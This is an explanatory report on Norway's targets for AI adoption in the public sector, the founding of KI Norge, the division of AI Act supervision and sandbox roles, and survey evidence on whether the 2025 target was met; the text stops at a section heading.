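# KI Norge and Norway's targets for AI use in the public sector

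## The 2024 digitalisation strategy and its targets for AI use

KI Norge ("AI Norway") is a unit within the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency that promotes the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in Norway and advises on it. The government decided to create it in 2025, and it opened in June 2026. In September 2024, the government had already published the Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *The Digital Norway of the Future*, a digitalisation strategy for the years to 2030. The strategy aimed for 80 per cent of government agencies to have adopted AI in 2025 and all of them by 2030.

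### The ministry, the agencies and the municipalities

The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance was established on 1 January 2024. It coordinates digital policy for the whole public sector but cannot command it, because under Norway's sector principle each ministry is responsible for its own field. *Bruk av kunstig intelligens i staten* (2024), an audit of AI use in the state by Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, shows how this affects the adoption of AI. The Ministry of Finance and the Ministry of Labour and Social Inclusion told the auditors that they had not instructed the bodies under them to adopt AI and had left the choice of technology to those bodies.

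The Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, Digdir, sits under the ministry. It runs digital services that many public bodies share, maintains common frameworks and writes guidance, including on AI. Datatilsynet, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, belongs to the same ministry.

State agencies, such as directorates, report to a ministry, so the government can instruct them. It does this partly through the Digitalisation Circular, which sets out their digital obligations. Municipalities have their own elected councils, and the government works with them mostly through KS, the Norwegian Association of Local and Regional Authorities. *We shall strengthen the prerequisites for digitalisation*, the third chapter of the Norwegian Government's strategy, describes KS as the government's partner in digitalising the public sector. It also warns that smaller municipalities may fall behind because they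 lack skills and capacity.

Norway is outside the EU but takes part in its single market through the EEA Agreement. A new EU act applies in Norway only after the parties incorporate it into the agreement and Norway gives it effect in Norwegian law, which can take years. A committee that reviewed Norway's experience with the agreement called the growing backlog of such acts a significant challenge.

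The most relevant EU law is the AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, including many that help decide on welfare benefits or hiring, must meet demanding requirements for documentation, data quality and human oversight. Lighter transparency rules apply to systems such as chatbots, whose users must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine. These requirements do not apply to most other systems.

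### What Norway had before 2024

Norway already had an AI strategy from 2020, with 51 measures and seven ethical principles that the government took from an expert group set up by the European Commission. Under these principles, AI should respect human autonomy and control, be safe and technically robust, protect privacy, be transparent, promote inclusion and equal treatment, and benefit society and the environment. The seventh, accountability, includes a requirement that all AI systems be open to audit.

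Stortinget's *Status tiltak fra KI-strategi 2020 (per september 2024)* (2024) lists 31 of the 51 measures as followed up, 18 as under way, one as stopped and one as not begun as of September 2024. The stopped measure was a platform for analysing health data, which was abandoned because of the Schrems II judgment, in which the EU's highest court restricted transfers of personal data to the United States. The measure not begun was a set of guidelines on who owns what when public bodies develop AI together with companies. The comment beside it is that the public sector is at an early stage with AI, which does little to explain the lack of guidelines. The label "followed up" is generous, since it covers a programme that linked start-ups with public bodies but had closed in 2023, and guidance on responsible AI that Digdir had released as a beta version.

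Riksrevisjonen judged the record more severely in a report published the same month as the new strategy. The ministry had never systematically evaluated the 2020 strategy and had no overview of AI use in the state. Digdir's only assignment under the strategy had been to write that guidance, and the auditors found little in it on how to apply the principles. They rated the ministry's efforts "not satisfactory", the mildest of their three grades of criticism.

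### Section 4.2 and its measures

Section 4.2 of the new strategy is devoted to AI. In the English version, *We will increase our efforts in prioritised areas*, the Norwegian Government aims to build a national infrastructure for AI, place Norway at the forefront of ethical and safe use, give businesses good conditions for developing and using the technology, and use AI in the public sector to improve services and make work more efficient. It also aims for "80 per cent of government agencies to have adopted AI in 2025" and for all of them to have done so by 2030. It repeats these two targets at the top of a list of sixteen actions it will take.

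Karianne Tung, the minister of digitalisation, had announced the 80 per cent target by April 2024, about half a year before the strategy. Digi.no's *Digitaliseringsministeren får kritikk for offentlig KI-mål* (2024) reports that it was criticised immediately. Lisa Reutter, a postdoctoral researcher who had studied AI in the Norwegian public sector since 2018, found it so unrealistic that she almost had to laugh. She objected that one has to find the problems before offering solutions, and said that funding, skills and political goals were lacking. Tung's deadline was "innen 2025", which can mean either before 2025 begins or before it ends. The strategy changed this to "i løpet av 2025" (in the course of 2025), which gave public bodies about fifteen months.

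Several other items on the list concern guidance and rules. The government promised to expand Digdir's advice on responsible AI and to make more use of regulatory sandboxes, where organisations test new solutions with help from the authorities. Datatilsynet had run one for privacy questions since 2020, but only five projects led by state bodies had taken part by the time of the audit. The government also planned to use the Digitalisation Circular to require agencies to follow principles for ethical and responsible AI whenever they adopt it. It wanted to bring the AI Act into the EEA Agreement as quickly as possible and to have a national structure to supervise compliance. Tung told the auditors in August 2024 that she aimed to have that structure in place by 2026.

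The government also wanted large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that work in both written forms of Norwegian and in the Sámi languages and that fit Norwegian society. These models learn from huge amounts of text, so the government would look into training them on text from public bodies and on Lovdata, the country's database of laws and court rulings. It would also investigate the need for computing power, since the Research Council of Norway had concluded that demand was growing much faster than supply. For research, it set aside NOK 200 million a year for five years, on top of roughly NOK 850 million that already went to AI and robotics through the Research Council. These research grants are the only funding that section 4.2 mentions.

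Little of this could have affected the 2025 figure. A national language model or a research centre takes years to benefit an ordinary office, and several of the promises are only to investigate. Guidance works faster, but in the preceding section, on data sharing, the Norwegian Government concedes that neither Digdir nor Datatilsynet had the capacity to meet the demand for advice on personal data, which many AI projects struggle with.

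### Whom the targets cover, and what counts as adoption

In the Norwegian wording, the 2025 target covers municipalities as well as the state. Regjeringen's *Fremtidens digitale Norge*, the original of the strategy, applies the target to "offentlige virksomheter" (public bodies), which ordinarily includes municipalities. Where the government means the state alone, it writes "statlige virksomheter". The English version translates both terms as "government agencies", which a reader would probably take to mean the state. Tung had earlier spoken of 80 per cent of the "public sector", which also supports the wider reading. The planned duty to follow the ethical principles applies to "statlige virksomheter", so the government asked municipalities to adopt AI without extending that duty to them.

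The strategy's first chapter lists the main goals for 2030, each with a present-day figure. The goal for AI reads: "All government agencies use AI as part of their task management." The present figure is 43 per cent. The Norwegian text limits this goal to "statlige virksomheter" (state agencies), and the list omits the 80 per cent target for 2025. The strategy thus contains two different goals for 2030, one that all public bodies shall have adopted AI and another that all state agencies shall be using it in their work. The government could have separated state agencies from municipalities clearly, as it did for information security. Its goal there is that all state agencies should have evaluated or improved their management systems, up from 80.9 per cent, and that 90 per cent of municipalities should have done so, up from 66.7 per cent. For AI, it gave no starting figure for municipalities.

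The strategy also did not define adoption, for which the Norwegian phrase is "tatt i bruk" (taken into use). Section 4.2 has a box explaining foundation models, generative AI and large language models, but the box does not specify how many employees must use AI, how often, or for what, before an agency counts as having taken it into use. It is therefore unclear whether a directorate where one office experiments with a chatbot would count alongside a tax authority that runs machine learning in its casework.

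The 43 per cent baseline is weaker than it looks. It comes from Riksrevisjonen, whose auditors wrote to nearly all state bodies in the spring of 2023. Of the 194 that answered, 85 had used, were using or were developing AI, which is 44 per cent when rounded in the usual way. To count, a body had to answer yes to at least one of three questions:

- whether it had adopted AI or had a project under way to do so
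- whether it had used AI in a one-off project since 2018
- whether it had broken off an attempt to consider, develop or use AI in the same period

A body that had considered AI and dropped the idea was therefore counted among the 44 per cent. The auditors' definition of AI included simple software robots that follow fixed rules, but excluded ordinary use of ChatGPT unless the body had adapted the tool or built it into its own systems. The sample also included health trusts and companies wholly owned by the state. The share was 73 per cent among health trusts and 36 per cent among the remaining state agencies.

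So the figure measures some experience with AI, while the goal beside it is about use in daily work. The strategy's second chapter draws on the same survey but is less optimistic and hard to reconcile with this passage. It reports that many organisations have started AI projects but only a few have solutions in practical use.

The goal for AI use does not name a survey for measuring progress. Its starting figure came from a single audit, while many of the other goals use figures from bodies that publish such statistics repeatedly, such as Statistics Norway. The government has since relied on the Employer Barometer, a survey of state employers that does not cover municipalities. AI use in that survey rose from 34 per cent in autumn 2023 to 70 per cent a year and a half later, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Dobling av KI-bruk i staten på halvannet år*.

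### Why the government wanted AI, and what worried it

The government's main reason for the targets is a shortage of labour. Norway's population is ageing, so care work is growing faster than the number of people of working age, and the ministry expects petroleum income to matter less. The government argues that welfare services can survive in their present form only if technology helps maintain productivity. Tung made the same argument to the auditors, calling AI part of the solution to the labour shortage. The other major reason is to improve services. The government expects faster and more precise diagnosis and less paperwork in hospitals, and it writes that AI and other labour-saving technology already shorten waiting times where hospitals use them.

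Riksrevisjonen, the National Audit Office of Norway, cited an estimate by the consultancy Menon Economics that full use of existing technology could save the public sector work equal to 155,000 full-time positions a year. *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* explains that the office reissued its report in October 2025 with a note on the estimate's method and uncertainty. Agencies' own aims were more modest. Of the 189 AI systems that the auditors examined in more detail, over half were meant to free up time for other tasks, and fewer than one in ten to reduce staffing. This fits the government's argument reasonably well, since an employer that cannot recruit needs to free up its existing staff's time. About three quarters of the respondents with systems in use reported achieving the improvement they wanted, but these respondents were the agencies' own contacts for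 the systems and were judging their own projects.

Section 4.2 of the strategy lists several risks of AI: the threat to privacy when public bodies use it to predict what individuals will need, discrimination through biased data and algorithms, violations of human rights and personal autonomy, disinformation, and attacks on important infrastructure. The government also expects many jobs to disappear and new ones to arise. The next section adds the energy that large models consume to these concerns.

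Yet the same text urges public bodies and businesses to dare to test and adopt AI quickly, and lists a willingness to take risks as one of the requirements. The adoption targets reward that speed, since an agency counts towards them whether or not it has checked its system for bias. The auditors closely examined four AI systems used to support decisions in casework or diagnosis, and found that nobody had analysed whether any of them worked equally well for different groups of people.

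## 2025: KI Norge's mandate and its place under the AI Act

On 26 March 2025, Karianne Tung announced that the government would create KI Norge within Digdir. This was part of a plan for enforcing the AI Act, set out in the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025). Nkom, the Norwegian Communications Authority, would coordinate supervision, and Norsk akkreditering would be the accreditation body. Tung promised a draft law before the summer and wanted it in force from late summer 2026. She said Norway was "on the same starting line as the rest of the EU", although the EU's bans on certain AI systems had applied since 2 February. The law was not in place in August 2026, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026).

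The announcement does not include the adoption targets. Tung called the AI sandbox a central tool in KI Norge's work and said its goal was to make Norwegian companies more competitive and give Norwegian AI systems better opportunities. She expected start-ups and smaller firms to benefit most.

DFØ (2024), the state's agency for public and financial management, considered Digdir as a possible coordinator of AI supervision, along with Datatilsynet, Nkom and a new body. If the government had chosen Digdir, the same agency would have promoted AI and coordinated its supervision. The government avoided this by choosing Nkom, but Nkom, Digdir and Datatilsynet all sit under the ministry that set the adoption targets.

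### The ministry's letter of 27 June 2025

Three months later, the ministry (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet) issued *Tildelingsbrev 2025* (2025), a supplement to Digdir's yearly letter of assignments. The ministry told Digdir to establish KI Norge, set up the AI sandbox with Nkom and Datatilsynet, and work out with those two agencies who should give guidance on what.

KI Norge was to operate from August 2026 and serve the public and private sectors. The ministry gave it two roles. As a promoter ("pådriver"), it should reach out widely and connect public bodies, companies and researchers. It should also have practical knowledge of AI and help organisations learn from one another's experience. As an adviser, it should work with Nkom and Datatilsynet to give guidance on responsible innovation, development and use. While setting it up, Digdir had to find out who its users would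 be and what they needed.

The letter provides no new money. The ministry asked Digdir to propose, by 4 August, how to move some of its existing resources to KI Norge. By 15 October, Digdir had to draft a full list of its AI-related tasks and the staff time they took, and recommend which ones KI Norge should take over. In March the ministry had promised a "new, expanded expert environment", but the June instructions look more like a reorganisation, at least to begin with.

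The timetable also meant that KI Norge could not help meet the 2025 target, because it would open after the year ended. It could help with the 2030 target, but the ministry did not mention that target to Digdir either. The ministry also did not say how many organisations KI Norge should reach or how much it should increase AI use.

The ministry ordered the three agencies to form a working group on the sandbox, led by Digdir and answerable to the three agency heads. The group had until 10 September 2025 to finish a plan for establishing the sandbox. It also had to propose how the agencies would run the sandbox together, including a decision-making structure that involved all three. Nkom would lead the work on dividing up guidance, and the ministry encouraged the agencies to write a cooperation agreement. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet gave Datatilsynet the guidance assignment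 in identical words. Final proposals on both the sandbox and the division of guidance were due on 14 November.

### Who does what

Nkom has the broadest job. Eckhoff, in *Norges KI-tilsyn*, a presentation by a senior adviser at Nkom, lists supervision, guidance for organisations and consumers, coordination with the authorities for each sector, and contact with the EU. Coordination matters because Nkom would not supervise everything itself. Nkom (2025), in its response to the draft AI law, goes through the division that the ministry had in mind:

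- Nkom would supervise high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, education, employment, and essential private and public services, including benefits.
- Datatilsynet would supervise certain systems in law enforcement, migration, the courts and democratic processes, if those parts of the AI Act apply under the EEA Agreement.
- Finanstilsynet, the financial regulator, would supervise financial institutions' high-risk systems.
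- Existing product regulators would supervise AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices.

Datatilsynet also keeps its responsibility for data protection law, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It therefore has a role in any AI project that uses personal data, whichever authority supervises the project under the AI Act.

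Norsk akkreditering assesses whether the organisations that want to certify high-risk AI systems are competent to do so, but does not examine the systems itself. KI Norge hosts the sandbox, promotes AI and advises on it, but the government gave it no supervisory powers.

The roles overlap most in guidance. Nkom is the guidance authority for the AI Act, Datatilsynet advises on privacy, and KI Norge advises on responsible use generally. A public body that wants to know whether it may store the questions people ask its chatbot could reasonably turn to any of them. The ministry saw this problem and left the three agencies to solve it.

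### How the AI sandbox works

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, as the ministry notes in a memo reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*.

The scheme is open to providers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or uses it under its own name. A public body that builds its own system can therefore apply. One that buys a finished product is a "deployer" under the Act and would normally take part as the partner of the company that made it. Schultz's presentation for Digdir, *Sandkasser etter KI-forordningen*, likewise gives the target group as providers whose systems are not yet on the market.

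The participant and the authority agree on a written plan that sets out the project's aims, conditions, timeframe and methods.

**Supervision and testing.** The participant then trains and tests the system for a limited period. The authorities give guidance and help identify risks, especially to health, safety and fundamental rights. The participant can test the system under real-world conditions if the authorities supervise. The authorities can stop the test if they find a serious risk that the participant cannot sufficiently reduce.

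The Act also makes it easier to use personal data. Under Article 59, a participant may reuse data lawfully collected for another purpose if the system serves an important public interest in certain areas. Schultz lists public health, safety, climate, critical infrastructure and better public services among them. Anonymous or synthetic data must also be insufficient for the task, the participant must keep the personal data in a separate and protected environment, and the processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned.

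When a participant leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the participant did, the results and what both sides learned. The participant can use the report as evidence that the system meets the Act's requirements. Supervisors and certifiers must take the report into account in the participant's favour, but it is not an approval of the system.

**Fines and liability.** A participant that keeps to the plan and follows the authorities' guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaching the AI Act in the sandbox. The protection covers other laws, such as the GDPR, only if the authority responsible for them took an active part and gave guidance on how to comply. The participant remains liable for any harm the test causes to others.

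Under these rules, KI Norge could not run the sandbox alone. According to the ministry's memo, the guidance that protects participants from fines comes from the supervisory authority. KI Norge is not a supervisory authority, so its advice alone would probably not protect them. Nkom has to be involved for the AI Act, and Datatilsynet for privacy law.

Datatilsynet's existing sandbox deals with privacy, whereas the new AI Act sandbox covers all the Act's requirements. The existing sandbox aims to encourage ethical and responsible AI, according to an evaluation commissioned by Datatilsynet (2023). Helse- og omsorgsdepartementet, the health ministry, described it to parliament as an extended guidance service, in contrast to sandboxes that can exempt participants from the law, which the ministry did not want for AI in the health sector. The AI Act's sandbox falls between these two types. Its participants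 must still meet the requirements, but they have a legal right to protection from fines and a legal basis for reusing some personal data.

### A hypothetical case: a municipality and its benefit applications

Suppose the draft AI law is in force, with the division of roles the ministry proposed, and a municipality is building an AI system to help process applications for social assistance. The system reads each application and the applicant's financial records, then recommends to a caseworker whether to grant the money. The municipality wants to train it on old case files.

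The system would almost certainly be high-risk, since it helps decide who receives benefits. An exception for systems that do not materially influence decisions might cover a tool that only sorts attachments. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, automatically evaluates their personal characteristics or circumstances.

| The municipality's question | Who answers it |
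|---|---|
| Is AI suitable for this task, and what have others learned from trying it? | KI Norge |
| How do we apply to the sandbox? | KI Norge, as its host |
| Is the system high-risk, and what must we document? | Nkom |
| May we train it on old case files? | Datatilsynet |
| Who checks that it complies with the AI Act once it is in use? | Nkom |
| Who checks that it complies with privacy law? | Datatilsynet |

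In the sandbox, the municipality might train the system on the old files under the special rules for personal data and then compare its recommendations with caseworkers' earlier decisions. Under those rules, it could not use the test to decide whether a current applicant received money. If the municipality instead bought the system from a company, the company would be the provider and would normally apply to join the sandbox. The municipality would take over the provider's duties if it put its own name on the system or changed it substantially.

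Norsk akkreditering would probably never deal with the case, because the AI Act lets the provider of this type of high-risk system check its own compliance without an outside certifier. In its *Høringssvar til KI-loven* (2025), the equality and anti-discrimination ombud (Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet) welcomed the law as a way to uncover discrimination by AI, but objected that it relied heavily on self-regulation and self-certification of this kind and feared that the supervision was too weak.

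No authority is clearly responsible for checking whether the system works equally well for all groups of applicants. Nkom would look at the quality of the data, Datatilsynet at the fairness of the processing, and the ombud at discrimination. In practice, nobody had made this check for the four systems that Riksrevisjonen examined closely.

### The consultation on the draft AI law

The ministry sent out the draft AI law for comment on 30 June 2025, with responses due by 30 September. It asked for views on eight points in particular, including how supervision would be divided, the independence of the supervisors and fines for public bodies. None of the eight concerned KI Norge or the sandbox, although several respondents commented on the sandbox.

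The respondents discussed here raised little opposition to the law in principle. *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), the response of Norway's national human rights institution (Norges institusjon for menneskerettigheter), supported bringing the AI Act into Norwegian law. Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet (2025), the directorate that runs the welfare agency Nav, largely supported the draft and backed Nkom as coordinator.

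There was more disagreement about how far to concentrate supervision. Nkom doubted that many authorities could realistically build up specialist legal and technical knowledge of AI at once, since they would compete for the same experts. It was open to taking on more of the work itself, particularly in the early years. It thought the worst outcome would be to coordinate sector authorities that lacked the capacity to supervise. Nkom had an institutional interest in this argument, but it also conceded that it had no tradition of supervising education, working life or social services, all of which it would have to cover.

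TEK Norge, a trade association for technology companies, went further in its consultation response, *Høringssvar* (2025), and asked for Nkom to supervise every high-risk use on the AI Act's list. It argued that a single product may handle recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification, and that its maker should not have to deal with a different authority for each. It wanted Nkom to be the single point of contact for companies and to provide written guidance within ten working days. That fits awkwardly with KI Norge, which the government was setting up as the national meeting place for the same companies. TEK Norge also asked for a clear organisational separation between guidance and sanctions. KI Norge provides some of this, since a company can ask it for advice without approaching the authority that supervises the company, but Nkom would still handle both guidance and sanctions.

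The AI Act gives bodies that protect fundamental rights special powers to obtain documents about high-risk systems, but each country must name those bodies. Forbrukerrådet (2025), the consumer council, pointed out that the ministry had discussed possible candidates without publishing a formal list. It considered the list essential because the Act otherwise follows the tradition of product safety law. Juristforbundet, the lawyers' union, called strong and independent supervision the key to trust. Nkom agreed with the ministry that the Act sufficiently protected the supervisors' independence and that no ministry should hear appeals against their decisions.

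TEK Norge supported cooperation between the three agencies on the sandbox but feared long queues. It considered the planned capacity far too small for a single scheme serving every sector, from finance to health to public administration. It also complained that the authorities had learned more than businesses from earlier sandbox projects. Its proposals included a four-week limit on processing time, priority for small firms, separate tracks for simple and complex cases, and documentation that companies could reuse when certifying their systems.

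The executive committee of Innlandet county council supported the sandbox but wanted regional and local authorities to have access to guidance and help with taking part (Innlandet fylkeskommune, *Fylkesutvalgets behandling av sak 102/2025 i møte den 23.09.2025*, 2025). It also asked for national templates for assessing effects on fundamental rights. An alternative proposal from the Progress Party to demand places in the sandbox for small municipalities lost by eleven votes to four.

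Both wishes are reasonable, but meeting one leaves fewer sandbox places for the other. The ministry had already told Digdir that start-ups and smaller companies should benefit in particular. Even many places for public bodies would do little to help meet the adoption targets, because the sandbox takes one project at a time and most AI systems carry no special obligations under the Act. A municipality that wants an assistant for drafting routine letters needs ordinary advice far more than a supervised test. KI Norge's general guidance is therefore likely to matter more for the targets than the sandbox.

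The proposal to fine public bodies is more directly relevant to adoption. Nkom supported the fines because a public authority that breaks the rules can seriously harm people's fundamental rights, but said it would concentrate on guidance in the first phase. Innlandet wanted special criteria for setting the fines so that they would not damage public services. TEK Norge accepted the fines in principle but warned that they would often make it rational for public managers to avoid AI, contrary to the government's strategy. It argued that a manager gains nothing financially from a successful AI project but risks a fine of up to 35 million euros and a scandal in the press if the project goes wrong.

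The 35 million euro maximum is misleading for most public projects because it applies to banned practices, and breaches of the requirements for high-risk systems carry a lower maximum. The argument still holds with much smaller fines. The adoption targets give agencies a reason to start using AI, but they don't protect a manager whose project fails. A public body that follows the guidance in the sandbox is safe from fines under the AI Act, but KI Norge can only advise projects outside it.

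## Whether the 2025 target was met, and what it measures

Public bodies took up AI quickly in 2025, even without KI Norge or an AI law. In a survey from early 2026, 66 per cent of them used it at least to some extent, so by that measure the public sector as a whole missed the 80 per cent target. State agencies as a group may have reached it, but the latest separate figures for them predate the deadline. The result depends heavily on how much use counts as adoption.

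### The Employer Barometer

The Employer Barometer goes out twice a year to the heads of human resources in about 200 state agencies. These agencies have just over 170,000 employees, according to Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Arbeidsgiverstrategi 2024–2027*. The survey leaves out municipalities, counties and the health trusts that run Norway's public hospitals.

In autumn 2023, the government asked agency HR heads whether they knew if their agency had adopted generative AI that year in work outside HR. Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or sound. In regjeringen.no's *Arbeidsgiverbarometer 2023-2* (2024), 33.9 per cent (38 of 112 respondents) answered yes, 52.7 per cent answered no, and 13.4 per cent did not know. More than half of the agencies with at least 300 full-time positions had adopted it, but only two of the 24 smallest had.

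The later figure of 70 per cent, which Teknisk Ukeblad took from a ministry press release, is harder to trace. The consultancies Rambøll Management Consulting and Comte Bureau analysed the survey's raw data for the ministry and arrived at 71 per cent, according to their report *Generativ KI i statlige virksomheter* (2025). The report's description of the method refers to the summer 2024 edition of the survey, which 122 of 196 HR heads (62 per cent) answered, but a footnote refers to the following edition. Either way, the answers came in at least six months before the end of 2025.

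The growth since 2023 is probably real, since the questions were nearly the same, but the wording allows an HR head who has heard of one pilot project to answer yes. In Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Statens arbeidsgiverbarometer 2024-1* (2024), the question covers adoption at any time in 2023 or 2024, so an agency that had tried a chatbot and given it up could still count. The press release described the 70 per cent as agencies using AI in their daily work, but the question does not mention daily work.

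The figure is also not comparable with the strategy's 43 per cent baseline, because the baseline left out ordinary use of ChatGPT, while the Employer Barometer covers only generative AI. The result also depends on which tasks the survey asks about. When the HR heads answered for their own HR work, 26 per cent reported using generative AI in autumn 2023, and 41 per cent did so in a later edition covered by digi.no's *KI-bruk er utbredt i statlige virksomheter*.

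### The first figures after the deadline

The 66 per cent comes from Ramboll's *IT i praksis 2026* (2026), the latest edition of an annual survey that the consultancy runs with Digdir, KS, TEK Norge and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). Between February and April 2026, people in charge of digitalisation, or with direct knowledge of it, said how far their organisation had adopted AI in internal processes and services. The share answering "to some extent" or more had been 20 per cent in 2024 and 54 per cent in 2025.

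This survey includes municipalities, as the target does in the strategy's Norwegian text. Of the 245 public respondents, 182 came from municipalities and counties and 63 from the state, so the result mostly reflects local government. Ramboll gives response rates of 74 and 26 per cent for the two groups, but these match their shares of the 245 answers, so they are probably not response rates.

The total is therefore a poor guide to AI use in the state. If 80 per cent of the 63 state bodies used AI, about 61 per cent of the municipalities and counties would have to use it for the overall figure to be 66 per cent, which is quite possible. The last separate state figure from the same survey, based on answers from 63 of 130 state bodies, is 62 per cent in 2025, up from 36 per cent the year before. Rambøll Management Consulting and Comte Bureau said this growth was in line with the government's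 target, which they took to cover state agencies only. Neither this figure nor the Employer Barometer's 70 per cent is enough to establish whether the state reached 80 per cent by December.

Municipalities started much further behind than the state. *Anvendelse av kunstig intelligens (KI) i Norge*, by the NTNU researcher Krogstie, reports that 88 per cent of municipal respondents to IT i praksis had not implemented AI, compared with 47 per cent of state respondents. *Tre av fire har tatt i bruk kunstig intelligens* (Wien, 2026) reports that three in four municipalities had adopted AI by November 2026, although most used it only to a limited extent. On that count, municipalities were still slightly short of the 2025 target almost a year after the deadline.

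### What counts as adoption

A hypothetical example shows how much the definition matters. Suppose a country has ten agencies with 500 employees each:

- Two do not use AI.
- Five have ten employees each who use a chatbot.
- Two have 150 employees each who use AI regularly.
- One has rebuilt its case handling around AI, and 400 of its employees use it.

Eight of the ten agencies have adopted AI, so the country meets an 80 per cent target. An agency with ten chatbot users counts as much as the one that has rebuilt its case handling. The share would fall to 30 per cent if adoption required a quarter of an agency's staff to use AI, and to 10 per cent if it required AI in the agency's main work. Of all 5,000 employees, 15 per cent use AI.

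The real figures vary just as widely. Ramboll's respondents placed themselves on a five-point scale and said which uses of AI were in daily operation.

| What counts as adoption | Share of public bodies, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI use to at least a small extent | about 93% |
| AI use to at least some extent | 66% |
| Daily use for analysing documents and writing drafts | 59% |
| Daily use of chatbots or similar assistants | 43% |
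| Daily use within specialist systems, for example to support decisions | 17% |
| AI use to a large or very large extent | 4–5% |

Norway was thus well above 80 per cent if slight use counts, but far below it if adoption means extensive use. Krogstie had noticed the same problem in 2024. The state was already close to 80 per cent if every body reporting even a little use was counted, while municipalities lagged behind even by that measure. Krogstie called the expectation vaguely defined and supported a request from IT i praksis for a more precise definition of what it means to use AI.

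### How deep the use goes

Employees' answers give a very different impression from those of their HR heads. In a survey of state employees in autumn 2024, only two in ten said they used generative AI to some or a large extent, according to Rambøll Management Consulting and Comte Bureau. Just over 8,000 people received the survey and 54.5 per cent answered. One explanation is that many agencies had restricted AI tools to pilot projects and test groups. The consultants also interviewed about 40 people in ten agencies, and several suspected that colleagues used ChatGPT and similar tools more than management knew. An agency can have both little approved use and a fair amount of unapproved use.

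The Employer Barometer also covers how extensively agencies use generative AI. Of the respondents, 86 per cent said their agency had explored commercially available tools, 48 per cent that it had used generative AI on its own data, 34 per cent that it had built it into its systems, and 18 per cent that it had developed its own solutions. Only agencies that had adopted generative AI seem to have answered, since 86 per cent is more than the 71 per cent that had adopted it. If so, about 24 per cent of all agencies had built it into their systems, and about 13 per cent had developed their own solutions. Large agencies were well ahead, and four in ten of those with over 1,000 full-time positions had developed their own solutions.

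Counts of projects also suggest that AI work was concentrated in a few organisations. In 2023, a register of public-sector AI projects held 178 projects from 58 organisations, and 12 of these organisations had 60 per cent of the projects. Digdir's *Kunnskapsgrunnlag om digitaliseringstiltak* (2025) listed more than 550 digital measures, of which only 30 explicitly mentioned AI. Digdir was collecting digital measures of every kind and acknowledged that its overview was incomplete, so the lower count does not mean that AI projects had become rarer. The gaps do mean that the government still lacked the kind of overview that Riksrevisjonen had found missing.

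AI was rare in older systems too. Krogstie cites a survey of Norwegian organisations in which only 2 per cent of their main existing systems had any AI component, although the organisations planned one in 10 per cent of the systems under development. More recently, Rognsvåg (2026) reports in *Staten bruker millioner på KI til egne ansatte* that staff use of AI cost five state bodies NOK 29 million in the first ten and a half months of 2026, and that software developers used the most. An ordinary caseworker may therefore use AI less than an agency's total spending suggests.

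### The case for a simple target, and against it

A target that every agency either meets or misses is easy to understand and measure. It also puts pressure on organisations that have not started using AI, which cannot learn how it might change their main work until they have tried it somewhere. Krogstie suspected that the government chose 80 per cent mainly to signal that using AI is the norm. A rough number is good enough for that purpose, and a detailed definition might even get in the way.

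AI use grew quickly after the government announced the target, but the target was probably not the main cause. Most of the agencies the consultants interviewed had made Microsoft Copilot available to their staff, and AI features were appearing in other software they already had. In Ramboll's 2026 survey, about seven in ten public bodies found the government's signals on AI clear and binding only to some extent or less. Organisations that did not use AI found the signals less binding than those that did, although they were the ones that most needed to change for the target to be met.

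The case against the target is stronger now that most organisations have started using AI. An agency that has met it gets no credit for going further, or for deciding after a proper trial that AI does not suit a task. Ramboll argues that extensive use by everyone is not necessarily a goal in itself and that how organisations use AI will matter more. Its 2025 study found that only one in ten state bodies had set concrete goals for the effects of AI, so few agencies can show what they have gained.

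The gains public bodies report are mostly in speed. In 2026, 83 per cent said AI had helped them complete tasks faster, at least to some extent, and 63 per cent said it had improved the quality of processes or services. Only 37 per cent said it had cut costs, and 10 per cent said it had reduced staffing. Ramboll concludes that individual employees save time but that their organisations rarely turn it into savings or new services. This is plausible, but the survey relies on organisations' assessments of themselves and does not measure how long tasks took.

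Two existing surveys could provide a better measure, and a target based on either would be harder to meet with only a few chatbot users. The survey of state employees runs every three years, and the next one, due in 2027, could show whether use has spread beyond two in ten employees. Ramboll already asks which kinds of AI are in daily operation.

### What holds public bodies back

Riksrevisjonen concluded in its 2024 audit that important conditions for using AI on a larger scale were not in place and coordination across the public sector was inadequate. Public bodies noticed little improvement before KI Norge opened. In early 2026, only 15 per cent of them felt to a large or very large extent that they received good support on AI from national authorities.

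**Skills and risk.** The most common major barrier is a lack of skills, which 42 per cent of respondents reported in 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2025. The share reporting uncertainty about risks, such as discrimination and breaches of security or people's rights, rose from 25 to 37 per cent. Ramboll's explanation is that organisations encounter these problems once they start using AI seriously. But the question also changed, from barriers to adopting AI in 2025 to barriers to adopting it "safely and responsibly" in 2026, which may have led more respondents to think of risk.

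Public bodies most want help with legal and regulatory questions. Guidance on these was requested by 74 per cent of state bodies and 71 per cent of municipalities. Among municipalities, the next most common request was for help with preparing and using data for AI, at 66 per cent. Of state bodies, 52 per cent wanted this help.

The state and the municipalities differ most on money. High investment costs were a major barrier for 47 per cent of municipalities but only 23 per cent of state bodies. Sommerfeldt (2026), in *KI i offentlig sektor 2026*, a commentary on a conference about AI in the public sector, concludes that the organisations that can afford to invest in digital transformation will also succeed with AI. Sommerfeldt works for Bouvet, a consultancy that advises such organisations, but the survey figures are consistent with this conclusion. If it is right, a common target for all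 public bodies is hardest to meet for those with the least money.

### From fewer employees to responsible use

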